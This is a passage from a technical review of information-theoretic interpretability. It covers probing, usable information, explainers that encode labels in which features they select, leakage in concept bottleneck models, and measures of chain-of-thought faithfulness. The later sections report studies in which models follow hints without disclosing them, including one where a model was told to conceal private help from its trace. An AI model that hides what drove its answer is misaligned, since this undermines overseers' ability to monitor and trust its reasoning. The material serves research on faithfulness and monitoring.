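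The paper also claims that the decay is exact when each step copies its input with probability α and otherwise outputs random noise. In that example, each step is said to shrink the information to α times its previous value. This holds only if a reader can tell noise from copies. Suppose the input is a coin toss, and a step copies it half the time and otherwise tosses a new coin. The output matches the input 75% of the time, so it carries 0.19 bits about the input, not the 0.5 bits that multiplying by α would give.

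Accuracy also did not always fall with distance. On a more natural task, finding a value in notes, Gemma-2-9b-it's accuracy rose from 33% with no filler to 82% with 2,048 tokens of filler, partly because it stopped declining to answer. With the single repeated filler token, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the right candidate first in 6.9% of trials at 256 tokens and 24.9% at 1,024. These increases are compatible with an upper bound that falls with distance, but distance alone can't explain the results.

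### What the probe result shows

The probe result is more informative than the ratio because a linear probe can fail, as it did at the embedding layer. By the final layer, the model had encoded the right value in a form that weighted sums could recover. The model's own output step also computes weighted sums of the rescaled final state, yet on these trials it scored another candidate higher. A different model could give the same answers without encoding the right value in this form.

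The paper also proposes a certificate. If the probe's guess has more mutual information with the right value than the model's answer does, the model must be failing to use some of the information it contains. This is correct, but it requires an upper bound on the answer's mutual information with the right value, and Fano's inequality gives a lower bound.

Applying Fano's inequality to the probe's 74% accuracy gives 2.32 nats, which the researchers call a proxy because it covers only trials where the model made an error. Those trials made up about 51% of the total, so even if the probe failed on all the others, it would be right on 38% of trials overall, which implies a rough minimum of 0.83 nats. The model's answers probably contain less information than that if its errors mostly repeat the second value, which is unrelated to the first, but the reported accuracies don't prove this.

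### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that depends on what a particular reader can extract. Let F be the family of prediction rules that the reader is able to use, for example all linear probes. The loss on each case is −log of the probability that the rule gave to the correct value of Y. Then

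I_F(X → Y) = (lowest average loss without X) − (lowest average loss with X),

where both minimums are over the rules in F. The reader can always ignore X, so the result is never negative. If F contains every possible rule, the usable information equals the ordinary mutual information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them. They contain almost no usable information for an analyst who can't break the code. Decrypting the messages makes the information about the plans usable without increasing the mutual information.

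Computation can therefore create usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for it. In the earlier example, Y is 1 exactly when two random binary digits differ. A linear probe gets 0 bits about Y from the two digits, but it gets 1 bit if a network first computes whether they differ and gives it the result. This is possible because the definition limits only the probe, not the computation done before the data reaches it.

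Processing can increase usable information, which explains how a probe can extract more from a late layer than from an early one. Arguments based on usable information therefore can't rely on the upper limits that the data-processing inequality provides, since an answer can contain more usable information about the world than the document it came from.

Usable information is easier to estimate than ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on how complex F is. If log-probabilities stay within ±10 nats, the part of their bound due to sampling is 0.54 nats for 10,000 samples at 95% confidence, and the complexity of F adds a further term. If no reader in F could memorize a hidden list like the one McAllester and Stratos used against ordinary estimates, the list doesn't change what those readers can extract,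 so it doesn't prevent estimation.

The same text can contain information that one reader can use and another can't. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) examined how well a language model could predict whether an AI agent would select a product from its listing, using more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. After the release of ChatGPT, the usable information about that decision rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase, while a study with human readers found little or no change. The rise means that the agent's decisions became easier to predict from the text, but not necessarily better.

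Frey and Ethayarajh also use a version of the measure that gives a value for each listing, which can reveal individual failures that a high average could hide. The value is negative when the prediction would have been better without the text.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduces a newer measure that separates data into structure that a limited observer can learn and a part that looks random to that observer. It too measures information and does not guarantee that a model will do well on a new task.

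### How powerful should a probe be?

Linguists and computer scientists had already argued over what probes measure. They trained probes to read properties such as a word's part of speech from a network's internal states, but worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that these tasks give each word a random label, so a probe that does well on them must be memorizing words.

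Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued instead that researchers should use the best probe they can find. They treated probing as a way to estimate mutual information. Any probe's average loss is at least the true remaining uncertainty, so a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound.

They then showed that this interpretation makes probing almost pointless. If BERT, an early language model from Google, gives every word in every sentence a unique internal state, those states contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentences themselves. A perfect probe of BERT would therefore reveal facts only about the language.

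Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show how practice differs from this result. For English, BERT's states reduced the uncertainty about parts of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23. FastText, which gives each word the same numbers in every sentence, reduced it to 0.39. But in six of the eleven languages tested, fastText reduced it slightly more than BERT did. BERT's states also determine the word, so they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's numbers do, but some of that information was harder to extract with the probes. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that future work should measure ease of extraction.

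In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) replied that probing does not aim to estimate mutual information. A code that assigns each sentence a unique integer has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's states do, but is far less useful. They recommended measuring usable information instead, choosing F in advance as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property.

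To measure what a network's layer adds to a simple baseline, such as the word alone, researchers usually train one probe on the layer and another on the baseline, then subtract the scores. Conditional probing gives the first probe both the layer and the baseline, so it doesn't penalize a layer for dropping what the baseline already provides. In ELMo, an early language model, the usual method gave 0.20 bits of extra information about parts of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word alone supplied.

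Pimentel later took a similar approach. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021), the amount of information also depends on how many examples the reader has learned from. Processing can increase it, and extra input can reduce it. With very few examples, a probe given BERT's states predicted worse than one given only the frequency of each label. As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches mutual information, or usable information if the reader's rules can't represent the true relationship.

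Hewitt and colleagues have the better argument on questions of faithfulness, because exact information can't distinguish one model from another. But a usable-information figure means little unless F is reported with it, and F should suit the claim. If the claim is about what the model's answer reflects, the reader should be close to the one the model actually has.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *From Representation to Readout*, a study of the traces that training examples leave in a model. At each layer, they measured how much information about the next token a linear probe could extract from the layer's state, and how much the model's own output layer could extract when applied directly to that state. Compared with the original model, two methods based on reinforcement learning lowered the output layer's score by up to 0.83 nats, while the probe's score changed by at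 most 0.10 nats in any of the trained models.

Dai and colleagues call the output layer's score "used information", but it can't be treated as a fraction of the information the probe finds. The score was negative in early layers, because the output layer can't yet decode those states. They expect it to exceed the probe's score at the final layer, because their probe is more restricted than the model's output layer. A low score in an early layer also doesn't show that the information goes unused, since later layers may use it.

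### What the logits reveal

Logits are the last numbers a model computes before it picks a token, one score for each possible next token. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much these scores reveal about things the model was not asked about. They showed models computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the picture contained a gray sphere. They then trained linear probes to read other facts about the scene.

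The results for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

| What the probe could see | Colour of the named object | Size of the named object | Average error in counting other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| About as many top logits as layers | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
| Baseline | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |

The top two logits, which correspond to "yes" and "no", revealed little about colour or size. A few dozen logits revealed the colour almost as well as the hidden state did. The probes could predict colour and size even when the question did not mention them, though less accurately.

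These figures measure usable information. In exact arithmetic, even two numbers could encode the whole picture, but a linear probe couldn't read it from them. The figures matter for privacy because some companies let users see a model's top logits. But they are weak evidence of grounding. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that the surplus scene properties revealed by the logits did not in practice change the probability of answering "yes" or "no".

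### Testing use by intervention

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change or remove it and observe the effect. Elazar and colleagues introduced one early method, which removes the directions in the hidden state from which a probe reads a property and measures how much the model's performance changes.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied this kind of test to a task whose correct procedure is known. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions the probes used did not reduce accuracy on the harder strings. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its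 matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

A model may still use a property even if removing it has no effect. The model might keep a second copy elsewhere, or use the information in a way that removal doesn't disturb. Sharma and colleagues found signs of this in their own models when they intervened on the inputs to the attention calculation instead. The directions for nesting depth and distance did contribute to where the model attended.

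A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the states for the parts of the image that contained objects altered the model's count, although probes could barely read the count from those states. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the same positions, but changing the states there had no effect. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped using a hint.

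Interventions need controls as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probing and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Comparing the trained model with an untrained network would help rule this out. The binding experiments compared the final layer with earlier layers of the same trained model. That comparison shows that the value became readable during processing, but it doesn't replace a test on an untrained network.

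The binding study did intervene inside the model, using activation patching. The researchers paired prompts that differed only in their filler, where the model succeeded on one and failed on the other. They copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the right value's score recovered relative to the wrong value's. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, copying the attention output from one late layer restored 18% of the difference, and in Gemma-2-2b-it, copying it from the final layer restored 36%. This is causal evidence that late attention contributes to the errors.

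The researchers also concluded that late feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, corrupt the answer. They based this on copying in the final block's output from the successful run, which changed the score by −20% in Qwen and −19% in Gemma. But a negative figure means the block favoured the right value less in the successful run than in the failed one, so it doesn't show that the block caused the failure. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figure was +7%.

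Restating the pairing is an intervention on the prompt, and the jump from 0 to 399 correct answers shows that the model could do the task when the pairing appeared close to the question. The jump doesn't show whether the content of the restatement or just its format made the difference. If the model relies on the content, restating the wrong value should lead it to give the wrong answer, and an irrelevant statement in the same format should have little effect. The researchers designed both controls but reported results only for correct restatements.

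## Explanations that carry the answer but not the reason

A common way to explain a model's answer is to point to the parts of the input that mattered, such as a few words of a review or a few pixels of an image. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, proposed choosing these parts by mutual information. Let X be the input, Y the output of the model to be explained, and S a set of k features that an explainer picks after seeing X. Their method, L2X, looks for the explainer that maximizes

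I(X_S;Y), where S contains k features

and X_S stands for the chosen features. The choice can differ between inputs, so the explainer might point to the ears in one picture and the tail in another.

Nobody can directly calculate the mutual information between the selected features and Y for a large model, so L2X trains two networks together to estimate a lower bound on it. A selector picks the features, and a predictor guesses Y from them with all other features set to zero. The better the predictor does, the higher the lower bound.

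Chen and colleagues proved that the best explainer picks, for each input, the features that minimize the expected value of −log P(Y|x_S), where the probability depends only on the values of the chosen features. But the predictor also receives the pattern of zeros that replace the other features. Because the selector has seen the whole input, this pattern can encode the answer.

### A code made of irrelevant pixels

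Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by the animal's shape and gives each answer half the time. Two corner pixels are black in every picture. A selector limited to one pixel picks the left corner when the classifier answers "cat" and the right corner when it answers "dog".

The explanation consists of a position S and a value V. By the chain rule,

I(S,V;Y) = I(V;Y) + I(S;Y|V) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

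An explainer can signal a model's two-way answer by which of two pixels it selects, even if the pixels themselves carry 0 bits about the class. The explanation can then have 1 bit of mutual information with the answer, the most possible for a two-way answer. An explainer that always picks a pixel at the tip of the ear, whose value matches the answer 90% of the time, gets only 0.53 bits. Maximizing mutual information therefore favours encoding the answer in the choice of pixel over showing real evidence.

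Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) described this problem in *Have We Learned to Explain?* and proved that it is general. Their proof assumes that the input determines the class, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that training penalizes each selected feature. Under these conditions, a jointly trained selector and predictor do best by using at most one feature per input. Picking one of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit can convey up to 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 needed to identify one of ten digits.

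L2X learned such a code in practice. Limited to one pixel per image, it predicted the digit with 96.0% accuracy. Jethani and colleagues then scored the same pixels with EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on randomly chosen subsets of pixels. Random subsets contain no code, so the evaluator learns only what the pixel values reveal. Accuracy fell to 11.4%, close to guessing. The exact figure is uncertain because each random subset kept about half of the pixels, so the evaluator would almost never have seen an image reduced to one pixel in training. Still, the value of one pixel alone could not identify a digit 96% of the time.

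*Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that an evaluator retrained on the explanations can learn to predict the label from the locations of the removed features. Retraining would therefore not reveal the problem.

Text selectors are also often trained cooperatively with a predictor. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) considers texts that contain trivial patterns unrelated to the label, and warns of spurious correlations even in clean datasets. The corner pixels show how this can happen, because their positions become informative only once the selector starts choosing between them.

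### Explanations that omit the deciding feature

A selector can also pick relevant features and leave out the one that made them relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. For a patient with chest pain, the best predictor of the risk of death may be a heart scan if troponin is abnormal and a chest X-ray if it is normal. An explanation that shows only the scan or only the X-ray then reveals whether troponin was abnormal, even though it leaves troponin out.

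*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) calls such a feature a switch and proves a more general version of the result. With the usual training objective, a selector can hide a switch at least as often as its most common setting occurs, without losing accuracy. The software replaces the hidden value with zero, and the predictor learns that zero stands for that setting. In tests on a switch with two equally common settings, L2X marked the switch as important in about 58% of cases and INVASE, a similar method, in about 51%.

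Their own method replaces hidden values with random draws from the data, so no single value can serve as a code. It identified the switch in a median of 100% of cases, as did REAL-X, a method by Jethani and colleagues that trains the predictor separately on random subsets.

Random replacement does not completely guarantee against leakage, because a selector could still choose features for their values. Ellinson and colleagues state that leakage is impossible if the replacements follow the correct distribution given the selected features. But suppose the two corner pixels are random, each black or white. For a cat, the selector keeps a white pixel if there is one, and for a dog it keeps a black one if there is one. The other pixel gets a new random value. If both pixels are then white, the image is a cat 75% of the time. The pair carries 0.09 bits about the class, although the original pixels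 carried none. This leak is small, and their experiments show no sign of it.

### Measuring encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) gave a general definition in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes if, once the values of the selected features are known, the fact that the explainer selected them still gives information about the label. They measure this with the conditional mutual information

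I(E;Y | values of the selected features),

where E is 1 if the explainer selected that particular set of features and 0 otherwise. The measure is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. Their score, STRIPE-X, takes the EVAL-X log-probability and subtracts 20 times this measure.

One of their examples shows why EVAL-X alone is not enough. Let a, b and c be random binary digits. The label matches a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and matches b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. The results, in bits, are:

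| Explanation | EVAL-X | Encoding | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the digit it points to | −0.47 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Always a | −0.88 | 0 | −0.88 |
| The digit c points to, without c | −0.64 | 0.15 | −3.57 |

EVAL-X gives the complete explanation its best score, but it ranks the explanation that conceals c above the one that always shows a. Maximizing EVAL-X can therefore produce encoding when explanations are limited to one feature. This happened with REAL-X when Puli and colleagues limited it to one of four patches of an image, and its explanations matched an encoding scheme on the whole dataset.

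EVAL-X also misses simpler schemes. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations for a model's predictions on film reviews by selecting words that tend to occur with the predicted label, without otherwise consulting the model. EVAL-X did not flag these explanations at any length from 10 to 100 tokens.

An explanation that does not encode has a STRIPE-X score of at least −H(Y), or −1 bit for a balanced yes-or-no label. A lower score therefore proves encoding, if the estimates are accurate. But computing the score requires estimating a conditional mutual information, which Shah and Peters showed can't be done reliably without assumptions about the data.

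Puli and colleagues applied the test to Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another, and ended either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model to give the sentiment towards the film and list all the words it had based its answer on. On over 70% of reviews, it selected the right adjective but left out the ending, which determined which adjective applied to the film. The score was −4.0 bits, far below the limit.

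An explanation can pass the test without being faithful. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that every document reporting success has a green logo, and a model reads only the results section. An explanation that always selects the place where the logo would be cannot encode the answer in its choice of location, because that choice never changes. It also has the maximum mutual information with the answer. But it is not faithful, because changing the logo would not affect the model's output.

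### Bottleneck attribution

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, work inside the model instead. They add noise to one layer of a trained image classifier and look for the places where the noise does no harm. If R is an activation in that layer, the next layer receives

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as R. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes. For each image, the method adjusts the values of λ to let through as little information as possible while keeping the probability of the target class high. The classifier's own weights stay fixed, so it can't learn a code from the pattern of noise.

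The score for each activation is the KL divergence between the distribution of Z for this image and pure noise. Averaged over images, this score is an upper bound on I(R;Z), of the kind used earlier for channels with known noise. For an activation one standard deviation from its mean, the score is 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5 and 0.02 bits at λ = 0.1. Adding up the scores at each position gives a map of the image, measured in bits. On two standard networks, the method outperformed all ten alternatives in five of six comparisons.

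Schulz and colleagues say the guarantee shows that areas with a score of zero are not necessary for the prediction. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound for scores near zero. If the scores in an area add up to D nats, then replacing the area's activations with noise, while leaving the rest of the mask unchanged, changes the average probability of any class by at most √(D/2). But an area of 500 positions that score 0.01 bits each has a total of about 3.5 nats. The bound is then above 1, so it doesn't rule out any change in probability, even though the area looks almost blank on the map.

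The guarantee is also worthless unless the model still makes the same prediction after the noise is added. When Schulz and colleagues set the penalty on information very high, no information got through, so the map was uniform and the probability of the correct class fell to 0. At suitable settings, the probability of the target class was usually close to 1. It can be higher than it was without the noise, because the noise also removes evidence against the target class.

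Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that a near-zero score doesn't show that the original network didn't use the area. Suppose a picture shows two monkeys and the network uses both, though either would be enough for its answer. The method can block one of them and give it a score near zero, and a different run might block the other, but blocking both would change the answer. The scores also apply to positions in an inner layer, each of which combines a patch of pixels, so a pixel in a blank area may still affect the answer through a neighbouring position.

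### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes the explanation part of the prediction. One network scores named concepts, such as "black wings", and a second step uses those scores to predict the label, such as the species of bird. Users can also correct a concept and see how the answer changes.

Concept scores can carry more information about the label than the concepts themselves do. Suppose every picture shows a zebra or a tiger, equally often. Both animals are striped, so the concept "striped" gives no information about which one is shown. If the model gives every zebra a score of 0.98 for "striped" and every tiger 0.96, both scores correctly indicate stripes, but the score also identifies the animal and so carries 1 bit of information about the label.

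Rounding the scores to yes or no removes this code. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls such rounding an ad hoc information bottleneck. Rounded concepts can still leak information if the two parts train together, because the first can learn to make errors that help the second identify the label.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two kinds of leakage. A predicted concept can carry more information than its true value does about the label, or about another concept. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage about the label as

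max(0, [I(predicted concept; Y) − I(true concept; Y)] / H(Y)),

averaged over concepts. In the zebra example, this is 1, the maximum.

The measure would be almost useless for soft scores if it used exact mutual information. As in the small tanh networks, almost any choice of weights gives each image its own score, which determines the label. Published figures instead reflect what an estimator can extract. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of their leakage measure depended on the classifier they used to estimate it.

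A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for a probabilistic version, and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's label prediction bypasses the concepts and draws on the image directly, which keeps its leakage score low but means that the concepts don't explain how it reached the label. Averaging over concepts can also hide leakage. For example, if small variations in two concept scores match for zebras and differ for tigers, the two scores together identify the animal even if neither does alone.

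### What information penalties achieve

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, train models to maximize

I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C),

where X is the image, Z a hidden representation, C the predicted concepts and Y the label. The last term is meant to remove irrelevant details of the image from the concepts. The table gives results for one version of the penalty on CUB, a standard set of bird photographs. The leakage score, called the Oracle Impurity Score, measures unwanted information within individual concepts.

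| Model | Leakage, original | Leakage, with penalty | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft concepts, trained jointly | 4.69 | 2.01 | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Hard concepts, trained jointly | 4.31 | 2.59 | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| Hard concepts, trained independently | 3.77 | 3.58 | 64.4% | 68.9% |
| IntCEM, which represents concepts by lists of numbers | 8.74 | 6.15 | 75.9% | 77.8% |

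The penalty cut leakage by more than half in the first model without loss of accuracy, but the change in the independently trained model was smaller than the variation between runs. The penalty also reduced leakage less when concepts were missing. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most predictive half of the concepts, leakage in the first model was 16.29 without the penalty and 13.26 with it.

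These are real improvements, but the theory doesn't fully explain them. One extra bit about the label in the concept scores adds 1 bit to I(C;Y) and raises the penalty by only β bits. At β = 0.5, which Galliamov and colleagues use in one comparison, the objective therefore rewards leakage about the label, and the separate training on concept labels has to prevent it. They also found that the original concept bottleneck models compressed the image more than the penalized ones did, despite leaking more, so low I(X;C) is not evidence of low leakage. They suggest that the original models discard useful information along with the irrelevant details.

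Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable because a list of concepts rarely contains everything needed to predict the label. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3% label accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model with very little leakage. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. He had trained the first model to predict the label well when given the true concepts, and with several of its concepts corrected, it was more accurate than the second model with all 22 corrected.

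On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five largest weights they used to predict each species, about as many as two training runs of the low-leakage model shared (4.45). Without the special training, the overlap was only 2.01. The higher overlap suggests that the leaky model used the named concepts in much the same way as the low-leakage model.

That is good evidence that the concepts affect the answer, but not that they fully explain it. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This reply confuses explaining the model's answer with explaining the correct label. If a model predicts only from yes-or-no concepts that it shows the user, those concepts completely determine its answer, even when the answer is wrong. With 500 unnamed activations, two images can have identical concepts and get different answers,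 and the explanation doesn't show why.

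## Reasoning traces: sufficiency, completeness and necessity

A language model can still use the prompt after it has generated its reasoning trace, so its answer may come directly from the prompt and not depend on the trace. Yet people often treat the trace like the concepts in a bottleneck model, as if the model computed its answer from the trace alone.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, turn this worry into three conditions. Let P be the prompt, C the trace (short for chain of thought) and A the answer. Influence should run along the route P → C → A, with no shortcut from P to A. They therefore require:

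1. **Sufficiency:** H(A|C) is low, so the trace nearly determines the answer.
2. **Completeness:** I(P;A|C) is near zero, so the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known.
3. **Necessity:** changing C changes A.

Jia and colleagues call these conditions logically independent, but sufficiency implies completeness. The prompt P can't remove more uncertainty about the answer A than the trace C leaves, so I(P;A|C) ≤ H(A|C). If the trace leaves 0.05 nats of uncertainty, the prompt can add at most 0.05 nats of information about the answer.

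Sufficiency and completeness are also easy to satisfy. Both hold if the model's answer always matches the one stated in its trace, however the model reached that answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained a model to answer hard mathematics problems correctly and found that 84% of its traces already contained the complete final answer.

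### Why necessity requires an intervention

Two models can write identical traces, each ending with an answer, but produce their final answers differently. One copies the answer from the trace, while the other ignores the trace and works the answer out again from the prompt, always with the same result. Their transcripts are identical, so H(A|C), I(P;A|C) and every other quantity calculated from transcripts are the same for both models.

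If a tester replaces the trace with one that ends in a different answer, only the first model's answer changes. Necessity is a claim about what would happen under such a change, so ordinary transcripts cannot show whether a trace is necessary, no matter how many are collected.

The change also has to affect a step that the answer depends on. Shen and colleagues tested detectors that insert mistakes into a trace and check whether the answer changes. The detectors worked fairly well on algebra problems, where each step depends closely on the one before, with F1 scores of 67 and 59 on two open models. On questions about biology and general facts, the edits often affected peripheral steps and left the answer unchanged. An unchanged answer after one edit is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use its trace.

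### Measuring the three conditions

Jia and colleagues propose measures that don't depend on a particular task:

| Condition | Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Entropy | A separate model's uncertainty about the answer, given the trace |
| Completeness | KL-DE | KL divergence between the normal answer distribution and the one when answer tokens can't attend to the prompt |
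| Completeness | Grad-DE | Prompt tokens' share of the answer's total sensitivity to small changes |
| Necessity | KL-Nec | KL divergence between the normal answer distribution and the one when answer tokens can't attend to the trace |
| Necessity | Grad-Nec | Trace tokens' share of the same total sensitivity |

The validation used graduate-level science questions with a hint, given to Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, and included only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen's traces did so in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful. KL-Nec ranked DeepSeek as more faithful, by a statistically significant margin, because removing the trace changed Qwen's answers less.

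The hint itself may explain the reversal. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 99% when it sees its trace and 90% when it sees only the prompt. The KL divergence is only 0.07 nats, even if the model normally copies its answer from the trace, because KL-Nec measures whether the model needs the trace to give that answer.

The validation is also limited because it ranks only two models, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. Acknowledging a hint also differs from depending on a trace, so a model could rank lower on acknowledgement and higher on necessity even if both measures were accurate.

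KL-DE has a different problem when answers are nearly certain. Jia and colleagues found that, in a model trained to repair code, KL-DE depended strongly on the entropy of the answer but did not simply rise or fall with it. The model's confidence can change KL-DE even when hiding the prompt shifts the log-odds by the same amount. Suppose there are two possible answers, and hiding the prompt lowers the log-odds of one by 2. The KL divergence is 0.43 nats if the model originally gave that answer a probability of 50%, but only 0.004 nats if it originally gave 99.9%.

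Jia and colleagues rely mainly on the gradient measures because they varied more smoothly. But the shares of the prompt, trace and answer tokens add up to 1, so when the answer tokens' share is small, Grad-DE is high exactly when Grad-Nec is low. The two measures then can't identify a trace that is complete but unnecessary. A longer trace may also get a larger share because it has more tokens.

KL-DE resembles the earlier upper bound on I(P;A|C), which compares the model's normal predictions with its predictions from the text of the trace alone. But Jia and colleagues only block the answer tokens from attending to the prompt. The model still attends to the prompt when it computes the trace's hidden states, and those states determine the prompt, by the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. A hint in the prompt could therefore affect the answer through the hidden states while KL-DE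 stayed at zero.

### When the hint shapes the trace

Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24, which is 408, and adds that a professor thinks the answer is 418. The model writes "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 78, so the total is 418." It then takes its answer, 418, from this trace.

All three conditions hold. The trace determines the answer, so the prompt adds no further information about it, and changing the total in the trace would change the answer. But the model wrote 78 instead of 68 because of the professor's remark, which does not appear in the trace. If the professor had suggested 428, the model would have written 88.

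A trace mediates a hint's influence if the hint affects the answer by changing the trace, and discloses that influence if a reader can learn from the trace that the hint mattered. Jia and colleagues describe an unmentioned hint as a failure of completeness, which is correct when the hint changes the answer without changing the trace. In the multiplication example, nothing affects the answer except through the trace, so completeness holds.

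Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used causal mediation analysis and found that hints can change answers through traces that don't mention them. They object to tests that label a trace unfaithful merely because it omits an influential hint. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed such a test passed on other measures of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints more often when allowed to generate more text, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

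Zaman and Srivastava call an omitted hint a sign of incompleteness, not unfaithfulness. Their use of "incomplete" is almost the reverse of the technical one. They would call the multiplication trace incomplete because it leaves out the hint, even though it meets the technical condition for completeness, I(P;A|C) = 0. They are right that omitting the hint does not prove that the model ignored its trace. But if a faithful explanation has to match how the model reached its answer, the multiplication trace is unfaithful, because a reader would blame a slip in arithmetic and have no reason to suspect the professor's remark. Shen and colleagues likewise count steps built to justify a predetermined answer as unfaithful, and about 42% of the unfaithful traces in their dataset are of this kind.

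Jia and colleagues provide evidence about both properties. They trained a small model on arithmetic questions with a hint that was correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong hints, but few of its traces contained the hinted number. Changes to the training method made the number appear much more often. One of these, called CoT Gradient, allows only the trace tokens to contribute directly to updates to the model's weights.

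The researchers tested mediation by altering the hinted number in either the prompt or the trace and comparing the effects on the answer. With ordinary training, the prompt's effect became increasingly dominant. With most of the modified methods, the trace affected the answer at least about as much as the prompt did. This is good evidence that the modified training moved the hint's influence into the trace. It is weaker evidence of disclosure, because the researchers counted any trace containing the hinted number as a mention, and the multiplication trace would count because it contains 418.

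In a later, more direct test of disclosure, Jia and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. Both models followed the hints about equally often. The model given ordinary training acknowledged them less and less as training went on, while the model trained with CoT Gradient kept explicitly acknowledging them at a stable rate. CoT Gradient therefore kept the hints' influence visible without making the model more resistant to it.

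Excluding the multiplication trace would require a fourth condition, about what a reader can predict. A reader who believed that trace would expect the model to answer 418 whatever the professor's hint was, but the answer would change if the hint did. Jia and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts that trains models to write traces that let a second model predict the first model's responses to altered prompts.

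### Dependence between the steps of a trace

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, examine whether each step depends on the steps that appear to support it. A language model first reads the trace and draws a graph of which earlier steps each step needs. For a step S, let U be its supporting steps, R the other earlier steps, and q the question. The chain rule gives

I(S;U,R|q) = I(S;U|q) + I(S;R|q,U).

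Liu and colleagues treat the information from supporting steps as faithful and the additional information from other steps as unfaithful. They add up both kinds over all the steps and the final answer, and the unfaithfulness score is the unfaithful share of the total. They also separate steps that lead to the answer from detours, which gives a second score, for inefficiency. A trace can be faithful but inefficient if the model actually follows a detour it describes.

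They tested the score by giving Qwen3-30B private help and telling it not to acknowledge this in its trace. In one condition, the prompt repeated the model's own earlier answer and said that an expert had approved it. In another, it supplied an outline of the reasoning. The unfaithful shares were:

| Dataset | Part scored | No help | Approved answer | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Final answer | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
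| MATH | Whole response | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Final answer | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
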